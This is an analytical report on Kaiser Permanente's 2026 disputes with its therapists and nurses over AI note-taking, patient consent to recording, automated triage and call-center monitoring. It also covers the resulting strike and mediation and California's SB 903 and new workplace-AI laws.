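Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser in Southern California, had a worse experience as a patient. Her doctor said the app would record the visit and did not ask for her permission. When Pacheco refused, the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable. Pacheco later changed doctors. This is only one case, but many patients know less about the software than she does and might not have realized they could refuse.

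Kaiser says that clinicians are also free to refuse. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, disputes how free they are. She represents colleagues in meetings where Kaiser is investigating them over late notes or trouble with heavy caseloads. She said managers there frequently recommend Abridge as a way to save time and avoid further discipline, which she calls "coercive." A recommendation from a manager with the power to discipline is more than a suggestion. But a manager who knew of a tool that might help a struggling employee and didn't mention it would also deserve criticism. The evidence of coercion would be clearer if Kaiser disciplined therapists who refused the software more severely than others with equally late notes.

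Some therapists fear that Kaiser will make the program compulsory and then expect them to see more patients. How realistic this is depends on how much time the program saves. If a full-time therapist's 30 or so patient hours a week were all one-hour sessions, saving 23 seconds a session would free less than 12 minutes a week, too little to see even one more patient. Jess Metzinger, an associate clinical social worker at Kaiser in Walnut Creek, spoke to Proof News of "five minutes of my time." Saving five minutes a session would free two and a half hours a week, enough for two more patients, but therapists would have to spend some of that time checking the drafts.

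### Where the recordings go

Metzinger doesn't think the five minutes are worth the risk of a data breach. Her concern is reasonable even if a breach is unlikely, because the harm could be severe. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, told American Community Media that a record of someone's lowest moments can be used against them in a way that a high blood pressure reading cannot, citing employment, child custody, immigration cases and security clearances. Deleting recordings after 14 days limits how many a thief could take at once, and encryption makes them harder to read, but neither protects the finished note. Adriana Webb, a Kaiser social worker in Los Angeles, said that many of her patients with sensitive diagnoses such as HIV don't want even the diagnosis in their charts.

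Abridge's privacy policy allows it to use conversations, with identifying details removed, to develop new products, including machine learning tools, Proof News reported. Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe said that Abridge does not use Kaiser patients' data to train its AI models. If so, Kaiser's patients have better protection than the general policy provides. But a company might also use transcripts to test a program or decide what to build next, and Staupe's statement, as Proof News reports it, doesn't cover those uses.

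Alvarez said that contracts between health systems and AI companies differ widely on such uses and on what happens to the data when a contract ends. Kaiser could settle much of the argument by showing the union the relevant clauses of its own contract, with the prices removed. According to Marcucci-Morris, Kaiser has declined to show her committee any proof of its safeguards.

How the data is used also affects the fear of replacement, because a company building a therapy chatbot would want transcripts of good therapy. Paul Boyer, a therapist at Kaiser's adult psychiatry clinic in Oakland, told Proof News that he had "no doubt" Kaiser would replace therapists with cheaper AI tools if that made it more profitable. Staupe replied that AI note-taking tools support health workers rather than replace them, and that no technology Kaiser uses substitutes for "the human connection that effective mental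 health care requires."

Boyer was predicting what Kaiser would do and had no evidence of a plan. If Kaiser deletes the recordings after two weeks and keeps them out of training, they would be of little use for building an AI to replace him. The prediction could still come true, because another company could train a therapy program on other people's sessions and sell it to Kaiser. Proof News found that one telehealth platform was already training an AI model on therapy sessions with the identifying details removed. Control over Kaiser's recordings would therefore protect patients' privacy better than therapists' jobs. To protect their jobs, the therapists would need something like the contract language they have demanded.

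These worries extend beyond Kaiser. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said there was "a lot of fear and anxiety about AI" in the profession, particularly about jobs, according to Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026).

### Lawsuits over recording without consent

In November 2025, patient Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that also uses Abridge. He alleges that a Sharp clinic recorded his appointment that July without his consent, and that he found out only when he read his medical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. In couples or family therapy, every person in the room would presumably have to agree.

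The more troubling allegation is that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). If a clinic's notes can record consent that nobody gave, an auditor can't rely on them to check whether clinicians are asking for it.

Saucedo wants the court to let him sue on behalf of other patients. The suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation under the state penal code, according to ArcaMax. At that rate, a health system that made 2.5 million recordings, as Kaiser's northern doctors did, could owe $12.5 million if it failed to get consent for one in a thousand. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. It has also said that it protects patients' privacy and does not use AI tools in therapy sessions, so a ruling against Sharp might not settle what counts as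 proper consent in therapy.

Patients filed a similar proposed class action in federal court on April 8, 2026, against two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, TechTarget reported. The suit also alleges that the systems used Abridge to record patients without consent. Kaiser is not a defendant in either case. Both cases concern whether the health systems asked patients for consent at all, so Kaiser's rule would be a good defense against a similar claim if its clinicians follow it. Pacheco's account suggests that at least one clinician did not follow it.

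### Senator Padilla's bill

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026 to regulate AI in psychotherapy. NUHW was one of its four sponsors, along with associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioral health providers, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The board was neutral on the bill, which became weaker in several respects before it passed. Padilla's office described the original version, and GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the final text.

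| Subject | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording therapy | Written disclosure and affirmative consent | Disclosure and consent could be spoken, with the consent documented in the record |
| Therapy without a licensed professional | Nobody could offer or advertise it unless a licensed professional was responsible | Nobody could advertise or claim to offer therapy through a companion chatbot; AI could not make treatment decisions without a licensed professional's approval |
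| Enforcement | Civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation | Licensing boards and other agencies would use their existing powers |

The bill lawmakers passed would have let a therapist ask for consent aloud and note the answer, although early coverage had described a bill requiring written consent. The therapist would have had to explain that the software was AI and what it was for, and a patient who refused would have kept all their rights to care. A therapist could not have simply announced the recording, as Pacheco says her doctor did, but the bill did not cover ordinary medical visits. It also did not require anyone to tell patients how long recordings are kept or who can see them, which Kaiser's therapists say is missing from the consent process.

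The bill would have banned companies from selling therapy data or training models on it "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law," which adds very little because doing so is already illegal.

The bill would have protected therapists under pressure to use the software more. If an employer "expressly or effectively" required an AI tool, a therapist would not have faced discipline under the bill for a violation caused solely by a feature outside the therapist's control. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. The word "effectively" might have covered the meetings Marcucci-Morris describes, where a tool is officially optional.

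The bill would have kept AI note-taking legal, because it listed preparing therapy notes among the permitted uses of AI. It would also have let a program talk to patients as a therapist does if a licensed professional reviewed and approved this, or if the federal Food and Drug Administration had cleared the program for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. The section on approval set no limit on how many patients one professional could oversee. An employer might therefore have had a few therapists supervise a program that did the work of many, so the bill could not replace a promise about jobs.

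The bill might not have applied to the E-Visit, although it barred AI from performing triage without a licensed professional's approval. It defined AI in the same way as the 2024 law on insurers' software, but its bans did not cover other algorithms, so they probably would not have applied to a program that only adds up points. If the E-Visit had counted as AI, the bill would have caused serious trouble for Kaiser, because it allowed AI to give patients a standard questionnaire and send the score to a licensed professional, but not to use the score to decide what level of care someone needed.

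The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 on August 30, and the Senate approved the final version 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto, but overrides are rare. The veto was awaiting consideration in the Senate as of LegiScan's last entry.

Newsom signed several other AI bills the same day. They include protections for clinicians who use their own professional judgment when AI tools are involved in patient care, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Illinois, Maine and Colorado already prohibit using AI to record or transcribe therapy without the patient's consent, Proof News reported. Kaiser's therapy patients in California still rely on the state's general rule on recording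 conversations and on what their clinicians choose to tell them.

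## The strike of March 2026 and the dispute since

On February 23, 2026, NUHW announced that its northern therapists had authorized a one-day strike. Voting ran from late January to February 21, and 92% of voters were in favor, according to *Kaiser therapists OK 1-day strike* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The union did not publish the turnout. If only half of the roughly 2,400 therapists voted, about 1,100, or 46% of the total, voted yes.

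UNAC/UHCP announced the end of its own four-week strike the same day, and about 31,000 workers were due back the next morning, according to news summaries in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning*.

### The charge behind the strike

The legal ground for the therapists' strike was NUHW's charge to the National Labor Relations Board over the new triage system. A strike generally counts as an unfair labor practice strike if the employer's breach is one of its causes, so the therapists could also protest about AI, outsourcing and schedules. Workers in such a strike have extra protection against permanent replacement. This made little practical difference in March, because Kaiser was very unlikely to hire permanent replacements for people who would be back the next day, but it would matter much more in a long strike.

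The protection also depends on whether the charge is sound. Kaiser could argue that the expired contract permitted the change, because it gave Kaiser the final decision on changes in duties. The union may also have filed too late. A charge normally has to be filed within six months of the alleged breach, and the new telephone system started in January 2024. NUHW doesn't say in its statements about the strike when it filed. If the union won, the board could order Kaiser to bargain over triage and perhaps to restore the old system in the meantime, which would help the therapists far more than a one-day strike.

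### March 18

Federal law requires unions to give health care employers at least 10 days' notice of a strike so that employers can arrange cover. NUHW gave two weeks. On March 4, Kaiser Permanente told staff that it had received notice of a strike from 6 a.m. on March 18 to 6 a.m. on March 19. The two sides met once more before the strike, on March 12, but neither made a new proposal.

Therapists picketed in five cities, and several hundred people marched to Kaiser's headquarters in Oakland, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Some of Kaiser's engineers joined the therapists. About 23,000 nurses also joined, and KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike* called their action a sympathy strike. The nurses outnumbered the therapists by almost ten to one, so the dispute over mental health care caused a staffing problem for Kaiser's other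 services that day. However, the figures for both groups appear to be the number of workers the unions represent, and neither union has published how many stayed off work.

Katy Roemer, a nurse in adult and family medicine, said the nurses at the strike wanted "AI that's transparent, that is allowing people to do their jobs," according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026).

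Kaiser said that its facilities were open. In its messages to staff before and after the strike, it didn't say who covered for the therapists or how many appointments it cancelled. As a rough comparison, NUHW cites 11,803 cancellations from the ten-week strike in 2022, or about 236 per working day. But Kaiser had time to arrange outside cover during that strike, so the daily number for a one-day strike could have been higher.

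Insurance Journal reported that the therapists treat an estimated 4.6 million patients. That would be more than 1,900 per therapist, so the figure must include all members in the region eligible for mental health care, most of whom were not in treatment.

### How AI ranked among the causes

When the National Union of Healthcare Workers announced the vote in February, it listed three objections to Kaiser's contract proposals: first, the scheduling rules and the time for work outside appointments; second, layoffs and outsourcing; and third, AI. News coverage presented the walkout as a strike over AI. The union listed AI first in its statement after the strike and kept it first in its summer campaign against the "Terrible Three."

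The union said the dispute was not about pay, KTVU reported. Pay was still unsettled, and NUHW made a counterproposal on wages within two weeks of the strike, but the union did not make pay the focus of its public appeal.

Patient-care time probably affected therapists' working weeks more directly than AI did. Emma Olsen, a psychiatrist at Kaiser in Vallejo and a union steward, told reporters that managers wanted therapists to see people "back to back to back" and were trying to "take all that time away" from notes and messages. She was exaggerating, because Kaiser had proposed to keep this time at 20%, but Kaiser conceded in April that its new definition would "in most cases" reduce it slightly. On this point, therapists were striking against a cut that Kaiser had proposed, whereas replacement by AI was something they feared.

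Some strikers blurred that difference. Raul Figueroa, a therapist in Sacramento, said that Kaiser "increasingly wants its patients to rely on chatbots," according to BenefitsPRO. Insurance Journal, however, reported that Kaiser did not use AI for therapy at the time, and that the union feared Kaiser would be tempted to do so once the technology was good enough.

The union's description of the triage system grew more cautious over the year. In February it said that telephone operators and "artificial intelligence" were deciding what happened to patients. After the strike it wrote of "a form of artificial intelligence" in the online questionnaire, and by July it wrote of "digital algorithms," which fits the evidence best. Carolyn Staehle, a therapist in San Francisco, made the stronger argument in March when she said that, whatever Kaiser called the technology, "it's not a human being" making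 the decisions.

### Kaiser's answer to the strikers

Two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente told the therapists it was "categorically untrue" that it intended to replace them with AI, and pointed to its hiring as evidence. It asked them to confirm that they would come to work on March 18, and accused union leaders of "encouraging you to walk away from your patients."

Lionel Sims, Kaiser's senior vice president of human resources in Northern California, made the same criticism publicly. He said Kaiser was "disappointed" that the union had called on therapists and nurses to walk out while Kaiser was still at the bargaining table, BenefitsPRO reported. Patients who lost an appointment had a real grievance, particularly if they then waited weeks for another. But Kaiser's objection that it was still bargaining is weak, because the last of 29 sessions had produced nothing, and the union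 had kept the strike short and given more notice than the law required.

Kaiser also said that the union's fear of layoffs rested on language that had been in its labor contracts "for decades." This may be true of its ordinary layoff rules, but it does not address NUHW's complaint about outsourcing, which is that Kaiser wants to reverse a promise in the expired contract.

### From the strike to mediation

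The talks resumed a week after the strike. At sessions on March 25 and 31, NUHW presented counterproposals on technology and wages. Kaiser complained that the union had still not responded to its plans for scheduling and the model of care. Each side mostly made offers on its own priorities and ignored the other's.

After two sessions planned for late April, Kaiser Permanente and NUHW did not meet again until June 4. According to Kaiser, NUHW brought no new proposals to that session, the 34th, and rejected Kaiser's idea of an AI committee. The two sides then agreed to mediation, in which a neutral third party helps them look for a settlement but cannot impose one.

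Kaiser Permanente and NUHW soon disagreed about when to meet a mediator. On July 1, Kaiser told the therapists that the union's leaders were "stalling" because they would not meet one before August. Kaiser was offering raises of 5% on ratification, 4.5% in October 2026, and 4% in each of the next two Octobers, which add up to the 17.5% it advertises, or 18.7% with compounding. None of the raises would be backdated, so delay cost the therapists more than it cost Kaiser, at least financially.

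In August Kaiser Permanente said that a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could have received up to $5,900 more if the union had accepted its earlier proposals. It also said that the same therapist could earn about $36,000 more a year by October 2028. The $36,000 includes step increases, which are raises for experience already built into the pay scale, so the new offer accounts for only part of it.

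### San Francisco takes the union's side

While the two sides waited for mediation, NUHW found support in San Francisco's city government. On June 30 all 11 supervisors voted to hold a hearing on Kaiser's proposals. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Committee of the Whole* (2026), the supervisors wanted to examine the possible consequences for residents, city employees enrolled in Kaiser, Kaiser's clinicians and professional standards. They asked union representatives and the chief executives of Kaiser's health plan and its northern medical group to report to them.

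The city had an interest as a customer. It and other local public employers pay Kaiser $508 million a year, or about $13,000 for each of the 39,000 employees and retirees covered. Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* gives a higher number, 69,000 city and county employees, without explanation. That figure may include family members.

The hearing took place on July 21, the day after NUHW filed its complaint about the E-Visit. Molly Parsons, one of three NUHW members who spoke about the disputed proposals, praised Kaiser for having doctors, pharmacists and therapists in one system. She said she could not understand why Kaiser wanted to separate mental health care from the rest and treat it as "a second-class service," according to NUHW. This was a good argument to make to a large customer, because the integration she praised is part of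 what Kaiser sells.

Tianna Lui, a therapist in San Francisco, said that LGBTQ+ patients had told her they waited "forever" to find a clinician with her background. She worried that automated triage left patients with one option to take or leave. NUHW's E-Visit trials support her concern for members with mild or moderate scores. Linda Michaels of the Psychotherapy Action Network told the supervisors that replacing therapists was "a very costly long-term gambit" that might save Kaiser money at first but would cost more later. She could be right, since untreated mental illness can lead to expensive care, but the union's account of her testimony includes no estimate of the costs.

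Kaiser's executives did not attend the hearing. Board President Rafael Mandelman took their absence as a sign that "the picture that's being painted by the workers is pretty accurate," KQED reported. Their absence doesn't establish that, because an employer may have good reasons not to debate its proposals in public three weeks before mediation, especially when most of the witnesses are on the other side. Still, Kaiser passed up a chance to explain to a major customer why it had accepted the technology clause in the south but would not accept it in the north.

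Kaiser had instead sent the board a letter on July 16, denying that AI makes clinical decisions, replaces licensed clinicians or provides therapy "instead of therapists," according to Becker's Behavioral Health. This was one of Kaiser's fullest denials, and the mention of therapy went further than its messages to staff in March. But the denial was in the present tense and did not address the therapists' questions about the next several years.

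Supervisor Chyanne Chen, who had called for the hearing after constituents complained, introduced a resolution that the board adopted unanimously on September 1. Vinasco reported that Kaiser nurses were picketing over their own contract the same day. According to NUHW, the resolution calls on Kaiser to withdraw the "Terrible Three" and "negotiate in good faith" an agreement that preserves therapists' clinical authority and Kaiser's integrated system. The union says San Francisco was the first city to pass such a resolution.

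It does not bind Kaiser. A city cannot write a private employer's labor contract, and federal law generally stops it from using its regulatory powers to force a settlement. A city has more freedom as a customer, but neither NUHW nor Becker's reports any threat to stop buying Kaiser coverage. Carrying out such a threat would make tens of thousands of people, many of whom may be happy with Kaiser, change doctors.

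The resolution is also poor evidence about the proposals themselves. The supervisors adopted the union's name for them after a hearing at which Kaiser did not testify. According to Becker's summary, the resolution objects to contract language that would give Kaiser "total authority" over AI, which is hard to reconcile with Kaiser's February offer to bargain when new AI changed working conditions. The same article states that Kaiser "said" it was using AI to screen patients, apparently a misreading of the union's press release, which attributes the screening to algorithms.

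### The last confirmed state of the talks

Mediation took place from August 11 to 14. NUHW said on September 1 that the mediation had brought no progress and that the two sides had set no further dates. By then the therapists had authorized a three-day strike but had not chosen a date.

That is the last confirmed state of the dispute. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no settlement, second strike or labor board ruling. Another strike would have been hard to miss, because the union would have had to give notice and would have wanted publicity. The two sides could more easily have resumed talks without announcing it.

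If the therapists had no contract by October, they may have lost a raise as well as back pay. In its July message, Kaiser offered a 4.5% raise in October only if they ratified a contract before then. Kaiser didn't say in that message whether the raise would otherwise be delayed or dropped. Dropping it would leave raises of 13% over the life of the contract.

### What the pressure has changed

Kaiser's proposals changed little between the eve of the strike and the end of mediation.

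| Subject | Kaiser's position before the strike | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 17.5% over four years, up from 17% | 17.5%, with no back pay |
| AI | Bargain if new AI changed working conditions | An advisory committee on AI; still no promise not to replace therapists |
| Layoffs and outsourcing | Wording that would allow outside referrals to eliminate jobs | No reported change |
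| Model of care | Sole discretion for Kaiser | No reported change |
| Scheduling | End the ratio of new to returning patients and redefine time outside appointments | No reported change |

Kaiser raised its pay offer by half a point in the proposal it presented on February 27, four days after the union announced the strike vote. The vote may have contributed to the increase, but the strike cannot have, because it did not begin until March. The offer was the same in August.

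The committee is the only new offer on AI since the strike, and it is doubtful whether the strike produced it. Kaiser had already agreed on a similar arrangement with the Alliance, whose members had not struck over the therapists' AI clause, so it might have offered NUHW one anyway. The committee is also not clearly better for the therapists than what Kaiser offered them in February. Kaiser did not mention its earlier promise to bargain in its June and August messages, and a committee that can only advise would be a poor substitute for that promise. If Kaiser meant to provide both, the therapists would gain a little.

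Public pressure has had more effect on what Kaiser says. By July it had told a city's Board of Supervisors in a letter that AI does not provide therapy in place of therapists. The union could embarrass Kaiser by quoting the letter if Kaiser ever bought a therapy program, but a therapist who lost her job could not file a grievance based on it.

A one-day strike was unlikely to achieve much more. Kaiser had a net income of $9.3 billion in 2025, KQED reported, and could reschedule most of a day's appointments. The therapists' earlier gains came from much longer strikes, ten weeks in the north in 2022 and more than six months in the south, where they won the technology clause. Even three days would be short by comparison. These two cases suggest why Kaiser might be willing to wait, since the therapists go without a raise until they have a contract, but they don't prove that only a long strike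 works.

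## The monitoring of nurses who answer patients' calls

The nurses who joined the therapists' strike in March also had complaints about software. About 1,000 of the 25,000 Kaiser nurses in the California Nurses Association (CNA) work in call centers, where they advise patients and decide how urgently they need care. These nurses are licensed to do this, unlike the telephone service representatives who take mental health calls. They object to how Kaiser times and scores them, which they say pushes them to hurry patients off the phone. Researchers use the term algorithmic management for this kind of supervision, in which software measures, scores or directs people's work.

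### What seven nurses said

In July 2026 The Markup, a newsroom within CalMatters, published an investigation based on interviews with seven current and former Kaiser nurses. They said that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time counts toward a monthly score. They also said that Kaiser uses other software to predict each day whether nurses are being unproductive or answering too slowly.

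They also said that Kaiser tells them to keep to a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. In the past they had about 10 minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves. Now they typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. They can get more time late at night, or after a hard call if a manager agrees.

The three nurses whom The Markup names in connection with performance meetings all attended as union representatives, so they know of more cases than an ordinary nurse would, but mostly cases in which a manager was unhappy. Others spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The Markup doesn't explain how it found the seven nurses, who are a tiny share of the call center staff, and it cites no scorecard, policy or meeting record from Kaiser. The nurses agree that the limit is 15 minutes, which is some evidence that it exists, although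 as colleagues in one union they may well have discussed it with each other.

### How a score could shorten a call

Call centers commonly track average handle time, which is the average time a worker spends on each call, usually including notes afterward. A monthly score can combine this average with marks for things like following the script, and give each a weight. Kaiser has not published a formula, so the example below uses assumed numbers for everything except the call itself.

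Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse in Vallejo since 2010, told The Markup about a call in 2025 with a suicidal man. It took more than an hour, because she had to stay on the line until the police reached him. She knew the call would throw off her average for weeks and that management might question her about it.

If she normally takes 25 calls a day, averaging 14 minutes, and this one lasted 65 minutes, her average for the day would rise to about 16 minutes, which is over the 15-minute limit. But her average for a month of 20 shifts and 500 calls would rise by only about six seconds. One very long call would therefore put her monthly average over the limit only if it was already close to 15 minutes.

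Sanchez's worry makes more sense if managers also look at individual calls, as the nurses say they do. She had accompanied colleagues to meetings where the managers' only complaint about a call was that it had lasted more than 15 minutes. Under such a rule, a 16-minute call counts against a nurse as much as a 65-minute one. The pressure would be greatest just before 15 minutes, when the nurse has to decide whether to ask another question.

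A 15-minute average is harder to meet for nurses who regularly have long calls. The nurses said calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. If one call in ten needed an interpreter and took 30 minutes, a nurse would have to average 13 minutes and 20 seconds on the rest to stay at 15 overall. It is not known whether Kaiser adjusts for this.

Some of what nurses cut from calls would never appear as a mistake. One nurse spoke to an elderly woman who took care of her daughter and had just learned that she herself had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back, fearing a lower score and a reprimand. The nurse had already worked out that the woman was in shock and not suicidal, so a reviewer checking only the clinical decisions might have found nothing wrong with the call.

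Pa Vue, who has spent most of the past decade in call centers, said she once lost points for repeating advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. She had also seen nurses get lower scores for overriding the software's recommendations or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. Kaiser may have good reasons for the appointment rule, but a penalty for overriding the software would give nurses a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong, which seems more dangerous than a time limit.

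### The test of software that rated empathy

The nurses say that in summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that assessed empathy and tone in the voices of both nurses and patients. Such programs generally learn from recordings that people have rated, then look for similar patterns of pitch, pace or wording in new calls. Nurses signed a petition asking for more transparency, privacy for patients and a say in the technology. The test ended in November 2024, but managers told union representatives that they might bring the tool back.

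One nurse told The Markup that the AI "would grade us wrong all the time." Kaiser has not published an error rate, and people can disagree about whether a nurse sounded kind. Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiology worker from another union, worried that the tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. That could happen if the people who rated the original recordings shared one idea of what warmth sounds like. Kaiser could check by having several people rate the same calls and seeing whether the software gave nurses with particular accents lower scores than the human raters did.

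Kaiser declined to answer The Markup's questions about the tool, including whether it had told patients that AI was analyzing their voices.

### Kaiser's denial

Kaiser told The Markup that it does not use average handle time to assess performance or "enforce call time metrics." It said its call center tools support quality assurance and have human oversight. Spokesperson Vincent Staupe would not give details of Kaiser's internal technology, citing "security and operational reasons."

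The first part of the denial would still allow Kaiser to question a nurse about each call that ran past 15 minutes, as long as it ignored her average. The second part seems to rule out such questioning, unless Kaiser regards a performance meeting as coaching and not enforcement. Sanchez said she had not seen anyone fired for long calls, which fits that reading. But a nurse who leaves such a meeting with a lower score would reasonably consider it enforcement.

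Either side could settle much of this by releasing a blank copy of the monthly score form, which would show whether it includes call time without revealing much about Kaiser's technology. The nurses' accounts are more specific than Kaiser's reply, but they don't prove that there is a company-wide rule. In 2002, Kaiser faced criticism for paying bonuses to call center workers, not nurses, for keeping calls short. The nurses said they had seen no such bonuses recently.

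### Whether patients are worse off

Nobody has shown that the time pressure harms Kaiser's patients. The nurses can't tell, because they rarely learn what happens to a caller afterward. In 2024 CalMatters asked the DMHC for patients' complaints about Kaiser's call times, and the request turned up none. This is weak evidence that the pressure is harmless, because patients don't know that a nurse may have a time limit. A patient who was wrongly told to stay at home would probably complain about the advice, not the length of the call.

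Michele Ramos, a patient advocate at Consumer Watchdog, thinks many of the problems she hears about start on the advice line. But most of the complaints she receives are about what happens in Kaiser's facilities, so the connection to the advice line is her inference.

There are also good reasons to watch how long calls take. In the example above, if every call lasted two minutes longer, the nurse would answer about three fewer callers in the same time. Those callers would wait longer, and some might be seriously ill. Hiring more nurses would shorten the queue without rushing anyone, which is one reason the union treats staffing and monitoring as related.

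If Kaiser gives each caller the next available nurse, whether a patient gets a fast or a slow nurse is largely a matter of luck. Kaiser could then study fairly cheaply how a nurse's speed affects patients. Among patients who called at the same time of day with similar symptoms, it could compare how many of those with fast nurses and how many of those with slow nurses went to an emergency room within the next week.

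The research The Markup cites is about workers. A 2023 survey of call centers in four developed countries, by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University, found that workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. An earlier study by the same researchers linked performance monitoring to higher rates of emotional exhaustion.

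These findings match what the nurses describe, but surveys cannot easily establish cause, since an already overstretched call center may be more likely to buy monitoring software. Doellgast argues that stress and burnout lead to mistakes, and that mistakes matter more in health care. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured harm to patients at Kaiser.

In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the national union to which CNA belongs, half of more than 2,000 respondents said that their employers used algorithms to analyze health records, for example to predict how many hours of care a patient would need. Two-thirds of those surveyed said they had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. This doesn't show how often the computer was wrong, because the survey didn't compare either judgment with what happened to the patient. The two-thirds also includes any nurse who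 had disagreed only once.

### The nurses' contract

CNA's contract for Northern California was due to expire on August 31, 2026. In a message to the nurses a month earlier, Kaiser Permanente called the first five bargaining sessions "constructive and respectful." Its list of topics discussed so far included nurse-to-patient ratios, training and the use of travel nurses, but not AI. CNA had declined to tell The Markup what it would ask for on AI. A separate contract for CNA's nurses at Kaiser's Los Angeles Medical Center was due to expire on September 30, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026).

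On September 1 nurses picketed at 22 Kaiser sites, including Los Angeles. The union accused management of refusing to address their concerns about staffing and AI. Deb Capistrano, a nurse in San Francisco, said in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals* that new technology "must be tested, regulated, and include us in the conversation." Her demand is about how Kaiser adopts technology, while the therapists want a promise about what happens to their work afterward. National Nurses United had already announced pickets for September 23, 2025, over layoffs and "untested technologies," among other things.

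The demands on staffing and AI overlap most clearly at the bedside. Amy Scott-Slovick, a nurse at Kaiser's Walnut Creek Medical Center for 29 years, told Local News Matters that a camera now replaces the employee who would otherwise sit with a patient who is confused or likely to fall. If the patient tries to get up, a remote monitor alerts the staff, and a nurse may have to leave another patient to respond. The Markup reported that CNA had stopped a similar pilot program, so practice may differ between hospitals, or Kaiser may have tried again. Neither side has published the number of falls with cameras and with sitters, the obvious way to judge the change.

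The nurses also picketed over staffing. Cathy Kennedy, a CNA president and former Kaiser nurse, said that patients are "a lot sicker now" and that each nurse needs to have fewer of them, according to KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026). Kaiser replied that it meets and often exceeds the state's required ratios and adjusts staffing each shift with a system it developed with CNA nurses.

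In *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026), Kaiser Permanente said that its technology does not interfere with nurses' clinical judgment or replace them in caring for patients, and that "these principles are already written into our contract with CNA." If that is accurate, Kaiser had already accepted terms for its northern nurses very close to those it refused for its northern therapists. That would make its refusal harder to explain, particularly since The Permanente Medical Group, its northern medical group, also takes part in the nurses' talks.

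The nurses' experience also suggests that such language may do little to limit monitoring. Timing a nurse's calls doesn't replace her, and Kaiser would say that it doesn't interfere with her judgment either. Lowering her score because she overrode the software is much closer to interference. If Vue's account is right, a grievance over the lowered score might succeed where one over the 15 minutes would not.

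CNA's contract also requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but CNA says Kaiser sometimes doesn't. The union now asks its members to report any new technology they come across. Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of its AI systems.

As evidence that its nurses are content, Kaiser says that a typical staff nurse in Northern California earns more than $100 an hour and that 95% of the region's CNA nurses stay from one year to the next. That retention rate is high, but it is weak evidence about the call centers, which employ about 4% of CNA's Kaiser nurses. Even if a quarter of the call center nurses quit every year, their departures would lower the overall rate by only one percentage point.

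The negotiations were still at an early stage on September 1, Local News Matters reported, and it is unclear whether the two sides have reached an agreement since. In the latest reported development, an arbitrator resolved a dispute over a payroll error dating back to at least 2021, according to KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (October 5, 2026). The union put the missing pay in the tens of millions of dollars. Kaiser disagreed with how the union described the case but said it would comply with the ruling, which doesn't affect the AI proposals.

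### California's new laws on AI at work

While CNA was bargaining, unions were also asking the legislature to limit workplace AI. CNA and the labor federation it belongs to supported about half a dozen bills in 2026. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several of them and vetoed Padilla's bill on AI in therapy. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which had sponsored some of the bills, declared victory. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that the new rules limit how employers can use AI to fire, override or monitor workers.

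The best-known bill is Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), a summary of reporting by CNBC and the Guardian, gives its main terms. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If they rely on one "primarily," a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The worker must get written notice that describes the data used and names a person who can explain the decision. Workers may also ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

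The other measures deal with emotions, clinical judgment and layoffs.

| What the new laws do | What they might reach at Kaiser | Where they might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Require human review when AI is the main basis for firing or discipline (SB 947) | Discipline based on the software that predicts whether nurses are unproductive | A low score or a talk with a manager may not count as discipline |
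| Ban employers from using AI to predict employees' emotional states | The 2024 test of tone and empathy | Kaiser could argue that the tool rated how nurses sounded, not how they felt |
| Protect clinicians who use their own judgment when AI is involved in care | Lower scores for overriding software | A nurse may have to show that the lower score was a punishment |
| Require notice to workers when AI causes layoffs | Job cuts that followed the introduction of AI | Kaiser could leave vacancies unfilled instead |

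SB 947 will probably change less in the call centers than its nickname suggests. The nurses say managers hold meetings and discuss particular calls, so a human is already involved. A simple call timer may not count as an automated decision system. Nurses would benefit most from the right to see the data behind a disciplinary decision, since they and Kaiser disagree about what that data includes.

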